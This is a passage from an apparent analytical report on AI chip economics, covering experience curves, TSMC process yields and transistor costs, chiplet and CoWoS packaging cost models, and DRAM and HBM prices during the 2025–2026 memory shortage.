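Both studies estimate about 20% per doubling, but the DRAM figure is per working chip, which includes yield, while the foundry figure is per wafer. A wafer costs the designer the same whether 29 or 43 of its dies work. Contracts protect the designer only from very bad yields. Goldberg and colleagues cite one that required TSMC, the largest foundry, to achieve a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. Above such a floor, the designer benefits from any improvement in yield as well as any fall in the wafer price.

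Foundries also cut prices before experience has lowered their costs. In the same model, the median Taiwanese price would have been 9% higher if suppliers had ignored the future value of experience. An early price cut may therefore reflect a foundry's wish for volume more than any fall in its costs so far.

### Experience or time?

A cost that falls with cumulative output usually also falls with time, and the two effects are hard to separate. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law with a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of output. They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including DRAM, transistors, beer and aluminium. For each technology, they fitted both laws to the data before a chosen date and measured how far the resulting forecasts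 were from later costs.

Wright's law did only slightly better than the others because output tends to grow exponentially. If cost falls as exp(−mt) and cumulative output grows as exp(gt), eliminating time gives Wright's law with *w* = m/g. For example, if output doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls by about 11% a year, and Wright's and Moore's laws both fit the record perfectly. Their predictions differ only when growth changes. If output began to double every year, Wright's law would predict a 20% annual fall in cost, while Moore's would still predict 11%.

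*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. The two laws' forecast errors were mostly in the same direction and of similar size. So although chips get cheaper to make as factories mature, we can't use these curves to estimate how much of the decline in cost a surge in AI orders would cause. Research and better machines would probably have caused some of it anyway.

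### What TSMC has disclosed about N2

N2, or "2-nanometre", is TSMC's newest process in mass production and its first with nanosheet transistors, in which the controlling electrode surrounds the channel that carries the current. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that in April 2025, two quarters before mass production, TSMC said N2's defect density was lower than that of its three predecessors, N3, N5 and N7, at the same stage, although a new transistor design might have been expected to bring more defects. However, in the article's description of TSMC's chart, N2 started with more defects than N5 had, then improved along much the same path as N3.

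TSMC attributes fast improvement to large volumes and a wide variety of products on the same process, because both expose faults sooner. N2 has plenty of variety, as customers had sent TSMC four times as many finished designs for it as they had for the 3-nanometre process at the same stage (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*). TechNode reported in April 2026 that N2 had been in mass production since late 2025 and that five factories would ramp up production during the year. It also reported that TSMC again described N2's yields as improving faster than those of the 3-nanometre process. The next major process, A14, is progressing faster than N2 did at this stage of development, according to Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*.

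These comparisons all come from TSMC and concern the rate of improvement. Neither Tom's Hardware nor TechNode gives the percentage of working dies, and even a percentage could mislead, because foundries often try out a new process on test memory, a small and very regular chip that can include spare cells to replace faulty ones. Suppose such a chip measures 50 square millimetres and has a yield of 90%. By the Poisson formula, the defect density is 0.21 per square centimetre, and an 800-square-millimetre AI die on the same process would have a yield of 19%, or 12 good dies per wafer. If spare cells had rescued some of the memory chips, the true defect density would be higher and the AI die's yield lower.

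For comparison, Feng and Ma assumed 0.13 defects per square centimetre for TSMC's 7-nanometre process when it was new, a figure they inferred from public data. If N2 started at that level, 35% of the large dies would work. That starting level is plausible because TSMC says N2 compares well with its predecessors, but the statement isn't enough to confirm it.

### Is a transistor still getting cheaper?

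Learning makes an existing process cheaper. For decades the industry gained far more by moving to a new process, which fits more transistors into each square millimetre. The cost of a transistor is

**wafer price ÷ (working dies per wafer × transistors per die)**

so a new process lowers it only if transistor density rises faster than the wafer price. Outsiders have to estimate the price, because TSMC doesn't publish what its customers pay. The $17,000 in Epoch AI's B200 breakdown is one such estimate, and the $20,000 used above is a round number for illustration.

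Several analysts think the gains ended long ago. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes a 2014 analysis by Zvi Or-Bach, which found that the cost per transistor stopped falling at the 28-nanometre process, in mass production since about 2012. Or-Bach has an interest in that conclusion because the company he runs sells 3D chip integration, an alternative to shrinking transistors. But Milind Shah of Google later presented similar results at a major engineering conference. In Shah's chart, each generation up to 28 nanometres cut the cost per transistor by about 30%, and later generations left it flat or slightly higher. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, explains that as processes become more complex, the cost of a given area of wafer now rises faster than density.

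Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, puts the turning point later. In Bajarin's cost model, transistors kept getting cheaper through N3E, a version of the 3-nanometre process, but that pattern broke down at N2 and its successor, A16. For a large AI die, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 on N5 and about $11 on A16, the middle of a range from the high single digits to the low teens. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin is more confident in the upward direction than in the exact level. The N5 figure is reasonably close to Epoch AI's. Nvidia counts 208 billion transistors in the B200's two dies, which use a process from the N5 family. At Bajarin's N5 rate, each die would cost about $560, compared with Epoch AI's $450.

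Rising factory costs explain part of the increase. Bajarin estimates that building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for N2 and A16, partly because the new transistor design makes many older machines unusable. Spread evenly over five years of full production, that is about $5,300 per wafer for N5 and $9,300 to $10,000 for the newer processes, excluding materials, labour and power.

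The two camps disagree less than their dates suggest. Bajarin describes the gains in the last few generations before N2 as marginal, and because wafer prices are estimates, a marginal fall is hard to distinguish from Shah's flat line. The answer also depends on when one compares the processes. Suppose a new process has 40% more transistors per square millimetre and its wafers cost 30% more. With equal defect densities, its transistors are 7% cheaper. But if the new process still has 0.1 defects per square centimetre when the old one has reached 0.05, its transistors are 39% more expensive on an 800-square-millimetre die. A new process will therefore look much worse in an estimate for a large AI die soon after launch than in one for a small or mature chip. The claim that transistor costs stopped falling rapidly after 28 nanometres seems well supported. The claim that transistors have become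 substantially more expensive at N2 and A16 is plausible, but the estimated size of the increase depends mostly on one private model.

Even a doubling in the cost of logic dies would raise AI users' costs only modestly, because the dies make up so little of an accelerator's price. If the B200's two dies cost twice as much and Nvidia raised its price to keep an 80% margin, the increase, spread over four years of continuous use, would add about 16 cents, or roughly 8%, to the cost of a chip-hour. Changes in the cost of logic dies therefore can't explain much of a 13-fold annual fall in the price of an answer.

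## Cost models of packaging: several small dies in place of one large one

Epoch AI estimates that packaging a B200 costs about $2,100, more than twice as much as its logic dies. The estimate includes the parts lost in failed packages. Chipmakers pay this much partly because packaging lets them build a processor from several small dies, which waste less silicon than one large die. It also lets them place memory very close to the processor.

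### What a package does

A bare die is brittle, and its electrical contacts are too small and too close together for a circuit board. The package protects the die, spreads its contacts out, brings in power and carries away heat. In a simple package, the manufacturer solders one die face down onto a *substrate*, a small board of insulating material and copper wiring.

A designer can divide a processor into several dies, called chiplets, and connect them with wires in a shared substrate. This is the cheapest way to join dies, but the wires are fairly coarse, which limits how many can run between dies.

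A silicon *interposer* allows much finer wiring. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC prints wires on a silicon wafer using an older process, attaches logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on it with thousands of tiny solder bumps, then cuts the wafer into pieces and mounts each piece on a substrate. The B200 uses a variant called CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the dense connections between neighbouring dies.

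*Hybrid bonding* joins two stacked dies face to face. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces flat and presses them together so that their copper pads fuse directly. Without solder, the pads can be very close together. According to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), TSMC spaced them 6 micrometres apart in 2025 and plans to reduce this to 4.5 by 2029, which would raise the number of pads per square millimetre from about 28,000 to 49,000. Heat is a drawback because stacking concentrates more power in the same area, according to *Enabling the Transition to Heterogeneous Integration* (Black, 2021), a presentation from the chip designer AMD.

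### The saving, and what the split costs

The 800-square-millimetre die described earlier cost about $690 on a $20,000 wafer with 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Suppose the designer splits it into four dies of 200 square millimetres. About 306 of these fit on the same wafer and 82% work, which gives 250 good dies at $80 each. Four cost $320, less than half the cost of the large die. Most of the saving comes from a defect now spoiling only 200 square millimetres of silicon, and the rest from small dies leaving smaller gaps at the wafer's round edge.

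The manufacturer gets this saving only if it tests the dies before assembly. If it joined four untested dies, all four would work in 0.82⁴, or 45%, of packages, the same as the yield of the large die. Engineers call a die that has passed such a test a *known good die*.

Testing a chiplet alone is difficult. Black points out that it may have few contacts that a tester can reach, may not receive full power, and may depend on a clock signal from another die. Some faulty dies therefore pass. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), an open-source cost model, distinguishes the share of dies that pass from the share that work, which is usually smaller. If a test misses one faulty die in 20, about 1% of the dies that pass are bad, and about 4% of four-die packages will contain at least one bad die.

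Chiplets also need extra circuits to communicate. If these add 10% to the area, each die grows to 220 square millimetres and the four cost $361. Assembly causes further losses. If each die has a 98% chance of surviving attachment, all four survive in 92% of packages (0.98⁴).

The table adds up these costs. The interposer price comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that a wafer of standard CoWoS packaging costs $12,000. About 50 interposers of 1,000 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so each costs about $240. The testing and substrate prices are invented.

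| | One large die | Four dies on a substrate | Four dies on an interposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working dies | $690 | $361 | $361 |
| Extra testing | – | $20 | $20 |
| Substrate | $30 | $50 | $50 |
| Interposer | – | – | $240 |
| Assembly losses | $15 | $36 | $57 |
| **Total** | **$735** | **$467** | **$728** |
| Total at half the defect density | $505 | $426 | $686 |

Splitting the large die saves 36% on a plain substrate but almost nothing on an interposer. Once the process has matured to 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the single large die is much cheaper than the interposer version.

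A single die also tends to be cheaper when the whole processor is small. A 200-square-millimetre design costs $80 as one die. Splitting it into four dies, with 10% extra area, lowers the silicon cost to $71. Assembly losses reduce the saving to about $5, which has to cover the extra testing and the more complex substrate.

### Why a late failure is expensive

A failed assembly step destroys everything already in the package. *NoP Generator* (2026), a method for designing chiplet systems, puts the expected loss at each step as

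**(1/y − 1) × (V + a)**

where *y* is the chance that the step succeeds, *V* is the value of the parts being joined and *a* is the cost of the step. Ignoring *a*, a step that works 98% of the time loses about $4 on average when it joins $180 of chiplets. With the B200's $3,800 of dies and memory at stake, the same step loses $78. Manufacturers therefore prefer to make and test the interposer's wiring before they attach any dies, an order called *chip-last*. Feng and Ma assume this order in their cost model because the alternative wastes good dies on faulty wiring.

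Cost models differ in which parts they count as lost when packaging fails. *CarbonPATH* (2026) adds the price of memory after allowing for bonding failures, so its cost excludes memory wasted in failed packages. Epoch AI includes that memory, which makes up most of the B200's $950 loss at a packaging yield of 80%. The logic dies alone would account for $225.

### Published comparisons

The best-known comparison is the one AMD published for its first EPYC server processor of 2017. The company's engineers, quoted in The Next Platform, compared a hypothetical 32-core die of 777 square millimetres with the actual product's four dies of 213 square millimetres each. The four dies used about 10% more silicon in total, but AMD estimated their final cost at 59% of the single die's. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* (2017) reports that AMD had announced this 41% reduction at a conference.

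AMD based the 0.59 figure on its own yield model and past defect records for a mature 14-nanometre process, and the explanation gives no separate cost for packaging. The figure is plausible for the dies alone, because the Poisson formula, with the same allowance for the wafer's edge, gives four small dies 0.59 times the cost of one large die if there are about 0.08 defects per square centimetre. If the 0.59 also covers a more expensive package, the defect density must have been higher.

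For the next generation, AMD put only the processor cores on the expensive 7-nanometre process and moved the input and output circuits to a separate die on an older, cheaper one. *AMD's chiplet design affords massive cost-cutting opportunities* (Knight, 2020) reports AMD's estimate that making a 16-core desktop processor as a single 7-nanometre die would have cost more than twice as much as making it from chiplets. A similar chart in Black's presentation, for the server version, compares only die costs.

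Feng and Ma modelled AMD's design themselves. Like AMD, they found that chiplets cut the die cost by up to half, but packaging accounted for 30% of the total cost of the 16-core version. If the chiplets cost half as much as a single large die and make up the other 70%, the packaged product costs about 71% as much as the single die would before packaging. They add that the advantage shrank further as 7-nanometre yields improved.

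In their broader comparison, which also assumes 10% extra area for links, interposers save money only on advanced processes, where defects are expensive. For a 900-square-millimetre processor at 7 nanometres, interposer packaging costs about as much as the dies. Splitting a processor into more, smaller dies saves little. Going from three chiplets to five reduces the cost of an 800-square-millimetre, 5-nanometre processor by less than 10%, while the overheads grow.

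These figures exclude design costs. Each new chiplet needs its own layout and set of masks, and Feng and Ma estimate that splitting an 800-square-millimetre, 5-nanometre processor in two pays off only after about two million units. A company can reduce design costs by reusing chiplets. If it builds a small, a medium and a large product from one, two and four copies of the same chiplet, it saves nearly three quarters of the chip design cost of the largest. Their model leaves out speed and power use, which are generally better on a single die because signals between chiplets travel further.

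The largest AI processors cannot be made as a single die, so there is no single-die cost to compare theirs with. A lithography machine can print at most a little over 800 square millimetres at once (the *reticle limit*), and the two dies in Nvidia's B200 together have about twice that area. Without advanced packaging, Nvidia would have to sell the dies as two separate processors with a slower connection between them.

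### How packaging buys bandwidth

Memory on a circuit board connects to the processor through a few hundred data wires, because the contacts have to be far apart, while an interposer has room for thousands. Black describes a Radeon graphics processor from 2015 that AMD placed on an interposer with 4 gigabytes of HBM. Its 4,096 data wires carried 512 gigabytes a second in total, or one gigabit a second each. To match that bandwidth with 512 wires across a board, each would have to run eight times as fast, and driving long wires at high speed takes more power. Epoch AI likewise says the B200's packaging makes its memory bandwidth possible.

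Higher memory bandwidth can justify an interposer that saves nothing on silicon. Spread over four years of continuous use, the B200's $2,100 of packaging and packaging losses comes to 6 cents an hour, or about 3% of the $1.94 chip-hour estimated earlier. If cheaper packaging halved the memory bandwidth, the hypothetical 70-billion-weight model's maximum speed for a single user would fall from 57 tokens a second to 29. For work limited by memory bandwidth, saving a few cents an hour on packaging would nearly double the cost per token.

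Stacking brings memory closer still to the processor. AMD bonds extra cache, a small and very fast memory, onto some of its EPYC 7003 processors, which raises their total cache from 256 to 768 megabytes. The larger cache speeds up programs whose data fit in it, but it is far too small to hold the weights of a large language model.

### Capacity and prices in 2025 and 2026

Packaging was one of the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. TSMC responded by expanding its capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI's figures from industry reports. DIGITIMES had forecast 88,000 for the end of 2026, but by June investors' estimates had risen to 120,000–140,000 (TrendForce,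 2026). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes its figure to market talk.

Packaging capacity was still short in mid-2026. On the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing EMIB-T technology. In August the head of TSMC's packaging business said the company was very close to meeting demand. The investors' estimates fall between these statements, with a shortfall of about 20% in June narrowing to 10% by the end of the year.

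Better packaging yields have probably saved more money than better logic yields could. TSMC says that CoWoS packages at 5.5 times the reticle limit now reach yields of 98% to 99%. Epoch AI assumed a packaging yield of 65% to 95% for the B200. A rise from 80% to 98% would cut the loss per good B200 from $950 to $78, saving about 14% of its production cost. The two companies' figures may not be comparable, because TSMC could be counting only failures in its own assembly steps, while Epoch AI counts every package that fails testing.

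There is less evidence on prices. Epoch AI finds that packaging fell from 19% to 15% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025 because spending on memory grew faster. Packaging spending still roughly doubled, from $4.0 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses fixed prices of $12,000 per wafer for standard CoWoS and $17,000 for CoWoS-L, so its data don't show whether packaging prices changed.

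### From round wafers to square panels

Round wafers waste more of their area as packages grow. A 300-millimetre wafer fits only four square packages measuring 100 millimetres on a side, while a 310-millimetre square panel fits nine and has 36% more area. TSMC is developing a panel of this size, called CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate). The Taiwanese press article *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026) puts the usable share at about 45% for wafers and over 80% for panels, but forecasts a cost reduction of only 10%. Cutting the B200's $1,100 packaging cost by 10% would save $110, which is less than 2% of the chip's production cost.

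Panels have not contributed to any price decline so far. TrendForce (2026) expects pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. Large panels tend to warp, and glass, a candidate material, can develop tiny cracks (TrendForce, *Advanced Packaging*, 2026). TSMC doesn't expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest processors, according to Shilov's *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (2026).

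### Packaging in consumer products

Chiplets on a plain substrate have been in home computers for years. According to TechPowerUp, AMD used the same eight-core chiplet in desktop and server processors, with up to two in a desktop part and eight in a server part, so the server business shared the cost of a design that also benefited home buyers. Hybrid bonding has also reached desktops, in AMD's Ryzen X3D processors, which have stacked cache.

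Interposers with HBM have mostly been used in data centres. The 2015 Radeon was a consumer card that used them, but nearly all gaming cards since then have used ordinary graphics memory, soldered to the circuit board around the processor. These cards are cheaper to make and don't need scarce CoWoS capacity, but their memory is much slower than a data-centre accelerator's.

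## Product and price series: memory density, bandwidth and cost

A machine's memory capacity limits which models it can run, and its memory bandwidth limits how fast they generate tokens. *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands* (2025), a tutorial from the memory-chip designer Rambus, divides bandwidth by capacity to get the number of times a second that a machine can read its whole memory. That number is the upper limit on a single user's tokens per second if the model fills the memory and uses all its weights for each token.

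The table applies this to several kinds of memory. The first two rows use Nvidia's specifications, and the others use round figures from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

| Machine | Capacity | Bandwidth | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 accelerator (HBM3E) | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 42 |
| RTX 5090 graphics card (GDDR7) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 56 |
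| PC with two large DDR5 modules | 128 GB | 102 GB/s | 0.8 |
| Phone (LPDDR5) | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3.2 |
| Flash storage card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 0.001 |

The graphics card's memory is fast but small. The PC can hold a model four times as large, but reading the weights takes more than a second per token. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its weights for each token would raise the PC's limit to about 8 tokens a second.

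The first four rows are all DRAM, the working memory of nearly every computer. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) explains that all varieties of DRAM use much the same memory cells and differ almost entirely in the circuits around them. A factory can therefore switch much of its output from one variety to another, which became important in the shortage of 2025 and 2026.

### Why the cell is hard to shrink

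A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor. A transistor connects the capacitor to a wire that many cells share. To read the bit, the chip switches the transistor on, and the charge flows onto the wire. A full capacitor holds only about 40,000 electrons, and spreading them along the wire weakens the signal about fivefold. An amplifier compares the wire's voltage with that of an idle wire nearby, boosts the difference and restores the cell's charge. The charge also leaks away, so the chip has to refresh its cells as often as every 32 milliseconds.

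The charge a capacitor can hold depends on its surface area. Each capacitor is a narrow upright cylinder, so its area is roughly its circumference times its height. To fit twice as many on a chip, the maker must reduce the diameter by 29% and, to keep the same area, make the cylinder 41% taller. Each doubling of density thus doubles the ratio of height to width. Patel, Koch and Tanj put that ratio close to 100:1, while a skyscraper comparison in Semiconductor Engineering implies about 30:1. Even at 30:1, the maker has to etch billions of deep, straight holes and line each with films a few nanometres thick.

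According to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), DRAM density once grew about 100-fold in a decade but only about doubled in the last decade. Ma and Patterson count bits per die instead. They find that capacity used to quadruple in three to six years, but that quadrupling from the 8-gigabit die of 2014 will take more than ten.

A different cell layout could give one more substantial gain in density. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the width of the smallest feature they can print, and the standard cell has covered 6F² since 2007. Standing the transistor upright under the capacitor reduces this to 4F², which fits 50% more cells in the same area. The Chinese maker CXMT plans a 4F² server product by the end of 2026, but Nam (2026) reports in *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* that its yields and actual shipments are unconfirmed. Samsung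 produced a working 4F² die in March 2026 and aims for mass production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die* (2026).

Micron, the third large maker, argues that the capacitor will cancel out much of the cost advantage. The company prefers to keep the 6F² cell until it can move to 3D DRAM, which would have several layers of cells in one die, according to DIGITIMES's *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026). TrendForce notes a worry that adding layers may raise costs.

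### Flash and HBM grow upwards

Flash memory, which keeps its data without power, has had layered cells for years. Its cells need no tall capacitor, so a maker can lay down hundreds of films and etch holes through all of them at once, forming a cell at each level. TechInsights' *2026 Storage NAND* (2026) includes a 321-layer chip from SK hynix. According to KED Global, Samsung said in 2024 that it wanted to exceed 1,000 layers by 2030. Ma and Patterson say flash capacity still doubles every three years.

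But flash is slow to read and wears out with repeated writing. Ma and Patterson recommend research on *high bandwidth flash*, SanDisk's proposal to stack flash dies in the same way as HBM. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes and read 1.6 terabytes a second, about as fast as a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack. It could store a model's weights, which don't change during inference, but a KV cache's constant updates would wear it out.

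HBM is a vertical stack of finished DRAM dies. The maker etches holes through each die and fills them with metal to form vertical connections (*through-silicon vias*), then grinds the die down to 30 to 50 micrometres. The maker then stacks 8, 12 or 16 of these dies on a base die that handles the signals, joining them with tiny solder bumps. An interposer links the stack to the processor.

Each joint can fail, and the losses compound as they do with chiplets. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives an example in which each joint has a 99% chance of working, so 92% of 8-layer stacks, 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks would work. The vertical connections also take up space on every die. SK hynix fits 0.296 gigabits into a square millimetre of ordinary DDR4 but only 0.16 into the same area of HBM3, so each bit of HBM3 takes up 1.85 times as much wafer area.

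Ma and Patterson list the main features of each generation (the last column divides bandwidth by capacity):

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack | Largest stack | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 GB | 32 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 GB | 38 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 GB/s | 24 GB | 19 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB | 34 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB | 26 |
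| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB | 32 |

Bandwidth and capacity have both grown 16-fold since 2013. A model that fills the largest stack therefore has the same speed limit as one that filled a first-generation stack, though it can be 16 times as big. Actual products differ from these maxima. Samsung's first HBM4 stacks hold up to 36 gigabytes and reach 3.3 terabytes a second, enough to read a full 36-gigabyte stack about 92 times a second.

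Those stacks cost close to $500 each, about double the price of HBM3E, according to Notebookcheck's *Samsung ships priciest AI memory Nvidia ever ordered*. The price per gigabyte rose from about $7 to $14 if both kinds hold 36 gigabytes, while the price per terabyte per second of bandwidth fell from about $210 to $150. Makers sell HBM under confidential contracts, so these figures are all estimates, and they don't agree well. Epoch AI, for example, assumed $15 per gigabyte for the B200's HBM3E. Ma and Patterson find that capacity and bandwidth both became 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, but their data come from a 2024 report by Citi, so the end of that series must be a forecast.

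### Seven decades of DRAM prices

Ordinary DRAM has a much better price record. John McCallum, a retired computer scientist, collected advertised memory prices going back to 1957. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* corrected them for inflation and found an average fall of 36% a year up to 2018, which is a tenfold fall every five years. From 2010 the price fell by only 15% a year, or by 12% in a second dataset.

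Ma and Patterson reprint McCallum's list with entries up to April 2025. These are some of them, in the dollars of the day.

| Date | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| 1957 | $411 billion |
| January 1980 | $6.5 million |
| January 1985 | $880,000 |
| November 2012 | $4 |
| February 2014 | $10 |
| June 2016 | $3 |
| March 2018 | $7 |
| June 2019 | $3 |
| April 2025 | $1.57 |

The price fell by about 35% a year between 1980 and late 2012, and by about 7% a year between the low points of 2012 and 2025. The recent entries also show two occasions when the price more than doubled and then came back down.

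Patel, Wang and Xie link the slower decline to these swings. When each new process sharply cut the cost of a bit, falling costs softened the effect of any shortage on prices. With little progress in density, the price depends mainly on whether there are enough factories, which take years to build.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

HBM takes wafers from ordinary DRAM. According to *Five Fun HBM Facts*, from the chip-industry newsletter mkwsemiconductors, HBM makes up 11% of all DRAM bits and should reach about 20% within four years. At 1.85 times the area per bit of ordinary DRAM, HBM needs 19% of the wafers to supply 11% of the bits, and would need 32% to supply 20%. If the number of wafers and their density stayed the same, that increase would cut the output of ordinary DRAM by 16%. Failed stacks would make the loss somewhat larger.

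Cloud companies also bought far more ordinary server memory. Their extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

DRAM inventories fell before shop prices rose. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, reports that inventories dropped from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* (Geerling, 2025) reports that a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit Geerling had bought for $209 earlier that year cost $650 on 4 December. In early 2026, German shops charged about 4.1 times as much for DDR5 as in July 2025, according to Notebookcheck.

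Spot prices for memory chips, which traders pay for immediate delivery, slipped in spring 2026 for the first time in nearly a year. A common DDR4 chip still cost more than 20 times as much as it had twelve months earlier, Tom's Hardware reported. Contract prices, which large manufacturers pay, kept rising. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives reported increases of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, with 20% expected in the fourth. Together these would triple the contract price in nine months.

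TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports the research firm Counterpoint's estimate that third-quarter DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average bit therefore sold for about 4.5 times as much. TechSpot reported that by August a gigabyte cost as much as in 2007.

Makers of consumer devices had to raise prices or sell less:

- **PCs.** Global shipments fell by 20% in a year, according to Hale (2026), in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*. A basic laptop memory chip reached $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row and more than double the price of a year before (Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).
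- **Phones.** In November 2025 the market researcher IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall by 0.9% in 2026. By August 2026 its forecast was a fall of 16.7%, according to the figures in Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Demand destruction is now measurable*. IDC expects phones under $100 to become permanently uneconomical.
- **Graphics cards.** Prices have soared, and Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, sees little prospect of relief. Memory makers are phasing out the older GDDR6, and output of GDDR7 is limited because server memory takes up the advanced production lines, as 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports.

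The price increase matters more to someone who wants to run models at home than to a data centre. Enough DDR5 to hold the 600-gigabyte model in the earlier accounting example would have cost about $2,000 at Geerling's old price and $6,100 in December 2025. Only one household would use that memory, whereas many users share each chip in a data centre. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At that price, the B200's 192 gigabytes would cost $4,600 to $8,400 instead of $2,900, adding 5 to 16 cents to a $1.94 chip-hour. If Nvidia kept its margin at 80%, that addition would be five times as large.

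Cloud companies are nevertheless spending a much larger share of their budgets on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash will take 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending grows by half. On those figures, spending on everything else would fall by about 9%.

Price rises had slowed by late 2026, but supply was still short. TrendForce forecasts that contract prices for ordinary DRAM will rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Long-term agreements cap the price on nearly half of purchases, which explains part of the slowdown. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This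 is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's statement that bit shipments are still growing, unless Han's sources mean the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements.

### Cycle or lasting slowdown

Memory has clearly not become cheaper over the past year and a half, contrary to the claim that hardware always does. Whether the claim has failed for longer depends on the cause.

**A cyclical shortage** would end once new factories open. Patel, Wang and Xie describe how demand from Windows PCs caused a shortage in 1993 and 1994. Memory makers planned about 50 new factories in response, and prices then fell by more than 60%. Later booms also tended to end within one or two years. Makers are expanding again, and they can also get more from existing factories by changing process. Samsung's 1c process gives about 70% more bits per wafer than its older 1a process, if yields are equal. Counterpoint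 expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

**A lasting slowdown** would keep memory expensive even if there were enough factories. Density has barely improved in a decade, HBM needs nearly twice as much wafer area per bit as standard DRAM, and the 4F² cell offers a one-time gain that Micron doubts will pay for itself. Patel, Wang and Xie expect this boom to be bigger and longer than earlier ones. The chief executive of SK hynix says demand will exceed supply beyond 2030, though the company benefits if customers believe this and sign long contracts. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts together imply that prices will rise a further 8% to 31% over 2027, without falling in any quarter.

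The price fell by 7% a year after 2012, instead of 35%, because density improved slowly. But the cells didn't get any larger in the year when the average price per bit rose 4.5-fold, so most of that rise must be profit margin, which new supply could remove. The evidence therefore favours a cyclical peak on top of a much slower long-term decline.

Makers' costs per bit would show directly whether the problem is a shortage, with costs still falling while prices rise, or a lasting slowdown, with costs no longer falling even on mature new processes. Makers don't publish these costs in enough detail, but outsiders can estimate them from profit margins and bits per wafer. Weeks of inventory and the share of wafers used for HBM would show whether supply is catching up.

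The lowest price in the next slump will be the clearest evidence of whether the old trend has survived. At 7% a year from April 2025, a gigabyte would cost about $1.25 in spring 2028. A low near that price would mean the trend had survived, while a low of $3 or $4, with factories idle, would suggest a lasting rise in the cost of making memory.

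## Retraining experiments: which algorithms made models cheaper

Cheaper parts explain little of the fall in the price of an answer. Logic dies are a small part of the cost of a chip-hour, and memory has become more expensive since 2025. Better algorithms are a more promising explanation because they reduce the computation needed. Researchers can also test them by training one model with an old method and another with a new one, then comparing how much computation each needs.

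### Measuring what a method saves

A language model in training repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its *loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. At a loss of 5.3, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.5%, and at a loss of 3, about 5%. If an old method needs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 3 and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 4.

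To measure a single improvement, researchers usually run an *ablation*. They replace one component of a modern model with its older equivalent, retrain the model, and measure how much more computation it needs to reach the same loss.

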